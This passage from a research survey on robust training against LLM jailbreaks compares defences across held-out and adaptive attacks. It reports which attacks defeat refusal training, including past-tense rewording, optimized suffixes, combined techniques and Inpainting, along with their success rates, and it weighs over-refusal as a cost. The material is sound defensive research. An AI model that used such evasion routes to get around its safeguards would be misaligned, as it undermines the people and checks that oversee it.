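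The gain in safety on Qwen depends heavily on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, which scored these results, classified the original model's responses as refusals on only 10.2% of the enciphered requests, compared with 97.7% for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the judge, A-GCRT raised refusals of altered requests from 48.2% to 59.4%, less than half the gain in the table. The fall in over-refusal depends less on the judge, since it also appears with GPT-4o, from 23.2% to 16.6%.

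A-GCRT's penalty caused that fall, and it needed both terms. With only the variance term, the model refused 74.5% of OR-Bench requests, and with only the other term it refused 48.7%. Disguising harmless requests doesn't explain the fall by itself. In a version of the Qwen training without restated requests, the model refused 76.0% with disguised harmless requests and 72.7% with plain ones.

This seems to conflict with the results in *WildTeaming at Scale* because the tests measure different things. OR-Bench contains undisguised questions on sensitive topics, whereas WIFA's harmless requests are general ones, such as how to reduce air pollution. A model can learn from these requests that a fictional setting is no reason to refuse, but not that a question about poisons may be harmless. To learn that, it probably needs harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, like the cleaned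 prompts that Xue and colleagues used.

### WIFA against unseen attack families

Wu and colleagues also tested 15 attack families not used in training. ASR averaged over Qwen, Llama and Mistral-7B was 47.2% for the original models, 9.7% after WIFA-Boost and 12.4% after A-GCRT. Against GCG attacks optimized separately for each finished model, ASR fell from 47.1% to 8.9% after WIFA-Boost and to 21.8% after A-GCRT.

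Five of the 15 families are not very new, since they are role-play templates that closely resemble one of the training disguises. Without those five, average ASR on Qwen still fell from 39.9% to 7.0% with WIFA-Boost and to 17.9% with A-GCRT, so the benefit extends beyond familiar role-play. The benefit is uneven, though. A-GCRT reduced the success rate of one family of attacks found by random search only from 71.5% to 54.0%. On Llama, the success rate of a cipher attack rose from 1.5% to 9.0% after WIFA-Boost and to 7.0% after A-GCRT.

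WIFA averages over a fixed collection of disguises without searching for the worst one, so it isn't a form of DRO. A-GCRT's variance term penalizes differences between refusal scores, including differences that do no harm, and gives no bound on the loss over a set of distributions. It therefore differs from the variance term in chi-squared DRO, though the two may look similar.

### An ambiguity set with harmless prompts

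A DRO version of WIFA could use the same disguises $w$ for both kinds of request and take a separate worst case for each:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{w}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\ell_{\text{refuse}}(\theta; w(x))\big] \;+\; c\,\max_{w}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\ell_{\text{answer}}(\theta; w(x))\big]$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight on over-refusal and also has to correct for the much larger SFT loss on long, helpful answers. The second term penalizes a model that refuses everything in a fictional setting, as do the harmless groups suggested earlier for group DRO. If the developer counts refusals instead of using the SFT loss, the worst case in the second term also becomes a certificate for over-refusal that covers every mixture of the listed disguises. To deal with sensitive topics as well, the harmless requests should include ones that match the harmful requests in subject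 and wording.

The harmless set can probably be smaller than the harmful one. Unlike jailbreakers, people with harmless questions have no reason to look for wordings that the model gets wrong. If anything, they rephrase until they get an answer. A developer can therefore use past usage to estimate how harmless prompts vary, with much less risk that users will deliberately write prompts outside the set.

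## Evidence on attack families absent from training

DRO guarantees don't cover attack families outside the ambiguity set, so only experiments can show whether a model will resist them. Many papers report results on "unseen" attacks, but their tests differ a lot in difficulty.

### Four grades of evidence

| Test | Attacks used | What a low ASR suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | New harmful requests in the families used for training | The model has not just memorized its training prompts |
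| Held-out family | A family with no examples in training | Refusal carries over to at least one new way of altering a request |
| Adaptive | Attacks chosen or optimized against the finished model | An attacker who studies this model can't easily get around its training |
| Any-attack | Several attacks or attempts per request, where one success is enough | Few requests have a weak spot that any of the attacks can find |

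The tests run roughly from easy to hard. The order isn't strict, because a model may withstand an adaptive attack from a family that was in the training data and still fail on a held-out family.

The any-attack test, which counts a request as broken if any attack works on it, is stricter than any guarantee from group DRO. Suppose five attack families each work on a separate 10% of requests. Every mixture of the five has an ASR of 10%, so group DRO gives a limit of 10%. But an attacker who tries all five on every request succeeds on 50% of requests. The group DRO limit doesn't cover this attacker because it assumes that the choice of family doesn't depend on the request.

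Averages hide the same problem within a single attack family. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the mean ASR over all attempts and the share of requests that at least one attempt breaks, because a low mean can understate how many requests are vulnerable. If exactly one of 100 jailbreak templates works on each request, the mean ASR is 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 gets a harmful answer to every request.

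The tests by Hu and colleagues included Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects a model's internal representations of harmful content towards refusal. On Llama-3-8B with this defence, GCG succeeded for 3% of behaviours, PAIR for 9%, Best-of-N for 56% and Inpainting for 92%. At least one of the five attacks tested succeeded for 94% of behaviours. With only GCG and PAIR, that figure could not have exceeded 12%.

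All four tests also need a measure of over-refusal. It is hard to be sure that an attack family is unseen, because most of these experiments start from a released chat model that its developers had already trained to refuse, and their training data may have included the held-out family.

### Past-tense requests

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many leading models refused harmful requests but complied when asked how people had done the same things in the past. They gave another language model 20 attempts to reword each of 100 harmful requests this way. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3-8B. These figures depend on which judge scores the responses, and a second judge gave 65% for GPT-4o. The first attempt alone succeeded for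 57% of requests on GPT-4o, so the increase doesn't depend only on repeated attempts.

The same attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, which searches for the worst suffixes during training, compared with 23% when the requests were made plainly. Training against the worst cases in one attack family evidently gave little protection against another family.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that preference training tends to carry over to other languages but not to other tenses. The usual distances between prompts would not have predicted this failure. In edit distance, for example, a past-tense version of a request is much closer to the original than a translation is.

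They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of past-tense refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
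| 30% | 0% | 61% |

After this training, the past tense is a known attack family, so the table reports a test on new requests. It also comes close to an experiment on reweighting, because every run used the same 394 refusals and varied only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them. Raising the refusals' share of the data from 2% to 5% stopped the attack from working on the test requests, and a KL adversary could make that change with a radius of only 0.016.

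However, over-refusal rose from 6% to 22%. Part of that increase may come from having fewer harmless examples, since the 5% run had about 7,500 ordinary conversations and the 2% run had about 19,300. Still, the results suggest that extra weight can protect against an attack family once training includes some examples of it, but that the extra weight also increases over-refusal substantially.

### A rule about the word "purple"

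Judges disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes it hard to tell whether a defence failed or the definition was vague. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) describes a test that removes the vagueness, in which models are trained never to output the word "purple". The researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, used 2,841 to train with DPO, and kept 285 for testing.

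Before training, the three models avoided the word on 11 to 15% of test questions. After training, they all avoided it on every question, but with optimized suffixes added, they avoided it on at most 3.5% of questions. A larger training set did not fix the problem.

Those suffixes were both new to the models and optimized against them, so the result can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and adaptation. Kim and colleagues separated them in a second experiment by adding ten suffixes to the training data, appending one at random to half of the prompts. The retrained models always avoided the word when tested on ten other suffixes that the researchers had optimized against the models before retraining them. When the researchers optimized suffixes against the retrained models, the rates of avoiding the word fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7% for the three models.

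By then suffixes were a known family, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the failure. Adversarial training did make the attack harder. On one model, it raised the suffix length needed from 100 tokens to 300 and the number of optimization steps from 500 to 2,300. The attacker in effect moved beyond the radius that training had covered, using an amount of compute that a determined attacker could obtain.

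The rule is artificial, and these attackers had access to the model's weights. Real refusal training also builds on what a model already knows about harm, and a model has no similar knowledge to draw on for a rule about a colour. But the experiment shows that training on prompts can fail to enforce even a perfectly defined rule, one that a simple output filter would enforce without error.

### AttentionSwitch and other recent defences

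Recent results on held-out families are better, and the most encouraging come from a method that does not use DRO. *AttentionSwitch* keeps the model's weights fixed and learns to rescale about a fifth of its attention heads by minimizing average loss. In the experiment on new families, each training set had 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts all drawn from a single source. The table gives the share of attacks rejected, averaged over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

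| Harmful training prompts | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Plain requests | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.9% (known family) | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| GCG suffixes | 93.7% | 98.1% (known family) | 92.3% |

Training on plain requests alone cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 42.8% to 5.6%. The defence also kept over-refusal on XSTest at about 10%. It may work so well with so little data because it trains on refusals that the undefended model already gives, and so only has to extend them to more prompts.

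The experiment used nine kinds of attack, but six of them search for strings of tokens, so they are closely related. Some attacks were also weak. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.4% of requests altered by UAT, one of the token searches, compared with 94.5% of plain requests. The three columns above are a fairer measure of how well refusal transfers between different families.

These attacks used fixed prompts that did not adapt to the defence. When GCG and PAIR adapted their prompts to models trained on plain requests, the average rejection rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR. For PAIR, the drop was largest on Llama-3.1-8B, which rejected 98.3% of the fixed prompts but only 78.3% of the adaptive ones. Without the defence, it rejected 71.5%. With 235 test prompts, that seven-point difference could be due to chance.

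Ordinary refusal training can look as good as *AttentionSwitch* unless it is also tested on harmless prompts. In the main comparison, all methods trained on a mix of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. SFT on 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks and *AttentionSwitch* rejected 96.6%, but the SFT models answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless instructions, compared with 97.7% for *AttentionSwitch*. SFT did much better on the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, which rejected 99.0% of attacks and answered 96.4% of the harmless instructions.

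Reinforcement learning doesn't consistently generalize better than SFT either. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which tries to stop reasoning models from relying on superficial cues when they refuse, tested 7-billion-parameter models on PAIR and GCG. The models trained with reinforcement learning resisted 96% of PAIR attacks, compared with 70% for plain SFT, but 84% of GCG attacks, compared with 92% for SFT.

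Removing the superficial cues raised the average over the three attacks from 82.7% to 91.7% for SFT and from 92.7% to 97.7% for reinforcement learning. These results cover about two attack families because PAIR and TAP work so similarly, although the paper treats the three attacks as having nothing in common on the surface.

WIFA, which averages over a fixed set of disguises, also passed some adaptive tests. In addition to results on 15 unseen families and on GCG, Wu and colleagues report that WIFA-Boost cut the average ASR of a random search against each finished model from 49.6% to 12.7%. With WIFA-Boost, the ASR ranged from 2% on Qwen to 26% on Mistral.

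A defence that withstands one or two adaptive attacks may still fail against later ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, including RPO. Their attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

### Where the DRO experiments stand

Most DRO methods for language models have not been put through any of the four tests. Jian and Yang present TPO as relevant to safe deployment, but neither they nor the other developers of robust preference training tested their methods against jailbreaks. The methods that were tested against jailbreaks differ in which attacks were absent from training.

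| Method | Text attacks used in training | Hardest test reported |
|---|---|---|
| TPO and other robust preference training | None | No jailbreaks |
| WARDEN with CAT or CAPO | None | Four attack types, each counted separately |
| WARDEN with MixAT | Paraphrased requests | Four attack types, each counted separately |
| CAT | None | Any of five attacks: 88% and 93% ASR |
| MixAT | Paraphrased requests and GCG suffixes | Any of five attacks: 77% and 75% ASR |
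| DAT | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any of five attacks: 36% and 18% ASR |

The two figures in each of the last three rows are for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. CAT and CAPO train only on perturbed embeddings, so every text jailbreak is new to them. MixAT trains on paraphrases, and the version Hu and colleagues tested had also trained on GCG suffixes, so its low ASR against GCG is for a known family. DAT has the best any-attack figures, but its hardest test, Inpainting, was not new to it.

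Inpainting was a held-out family for the other defences, and it succeeded for at least three-quarters of behaviours against each of them. Its highest success rate on Llama-3-8B was 94%, against latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations. These results look very different from those for AttentionSwitch, perhaps because Inpainting is a much stronger attack than a fixed list of prompts. It gets many attempts at each behaviour and needs only one to succeed.

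No published experiment appears to train one model with DRO and another with ERM on the same jailbreak families, then test both on a family left out of training. WARDEN comes closest, because Zhang and colleagues changed only how training weights the examples and tested the models on text attacks that were not used in CAT or CAPO training.

For CAPO on Mistral-7B, solving for $\lambda$ at each step lowered ASR from 29% to 7.5% on human-written jailbreaks, from 25% to 15% on AutoDAN and from 55% to 27.5% on GCG. The average over these three fell by 54%, but ASR on plain requests, which were not new, fell by 52%. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests more often in any form, without becoming especially robust to disguises.

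The results for CAT on Mistral-7B avoid this problem because that model already refused nearly all plain requests. With the same version of WARDEN, GCG's successes fell from 13 to 7 of the 40 requests. That drop is smaller than the difference described earlier between two copies of Llama-3-8B that both used plain CAT. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the KL weights helped against new attack families in particular.

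A simple experiment could compare ERM, KL-DRO and group DRO directly. A researcher could train models with each method on four of five attack families, test them on the fifth, and repeat this with each family held out and over several training runs. The models would all need about the same over-refusal rate, since otherwise the one that refuses most would have an unfair advantage. About 200 test requests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 20% and 10%.

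Theory doesn't predict which method would do better on the fifth family. Neither adversary can give that family any weight, so DRO would have to help indirectly. Extra weight on difficult disguises might teach the model to look past disguises in general, or it might make the model concentrate on quirks of the hardest training family and do worse on the new one.

### Whether new families combine old ones

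A set built from known attacks could cover many future ones if new jailbreaks mostly combine old techniques. Combinations can work even when the individual techniques mostly fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested several techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The attack success rate was 14.3% for the individual techniques and 71.4% when they were combined. These percentages are one seventh and five sevenths, rounded, so the test may have been very small.

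The result matters for group DRO because the method covers every mixture of the attack families it is given, but not combinations of their techniques. If half of the prompts in a mixture use role-play and the other half are translations, none of them is a translated role-play. A model could therefore have a robust risk near zero over all mixtures of the two families and still comply with every translated role-play.

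A developer could instead define the ambiguity set by the alterations. Applying up to three of ten known alterations in sequence, without repeats, gives 10 + 90 + 720 = 820 possible sequences. That is too many to collect by hand, but a program could generate them during training.

The number of alterations would also be a more sensible ground cost than edit distance. A plain request would be at distance 0, its translation at distance 1 and a translated role-play at distance 2. A $W_\infty$ ball of radius 3 around the plain requests would then contain every sequence of up to three alterations. Edit distance puts "forge a passport" next to "renew a passport", but this distance would not, because the alterations keep the original intent. The developer would still have to check that each combination leaves the request understandable, and would need harmless requests altered in the same ways to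 limit over-refusal.

A set built only from combinations of known alterations would give no protection against a new one. Training on every combination of role-play, translation and optimized suffixes would not have included past-tense rewording, which is hard to describe as a combination of the three. It would not have included the future tense either, which researchers found also worked once they knew about the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report an attack success rate of 61% for future-tense requests on GPT-4o.

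AttentionSwitch's success with plain requests suggests that a model doesn't always need examples of an alteration to resist it. But the Inpainting results show that defences with broader training can still fail almost completely on a strong new attack. It would be useful to measure what share of past jailbreaks could have been built from ones published earlier, which would give a rough idea of how much a set of combinations could cover. That share could fall once models learn to resist combinations, because attackers would have more reason to look for new alterations.
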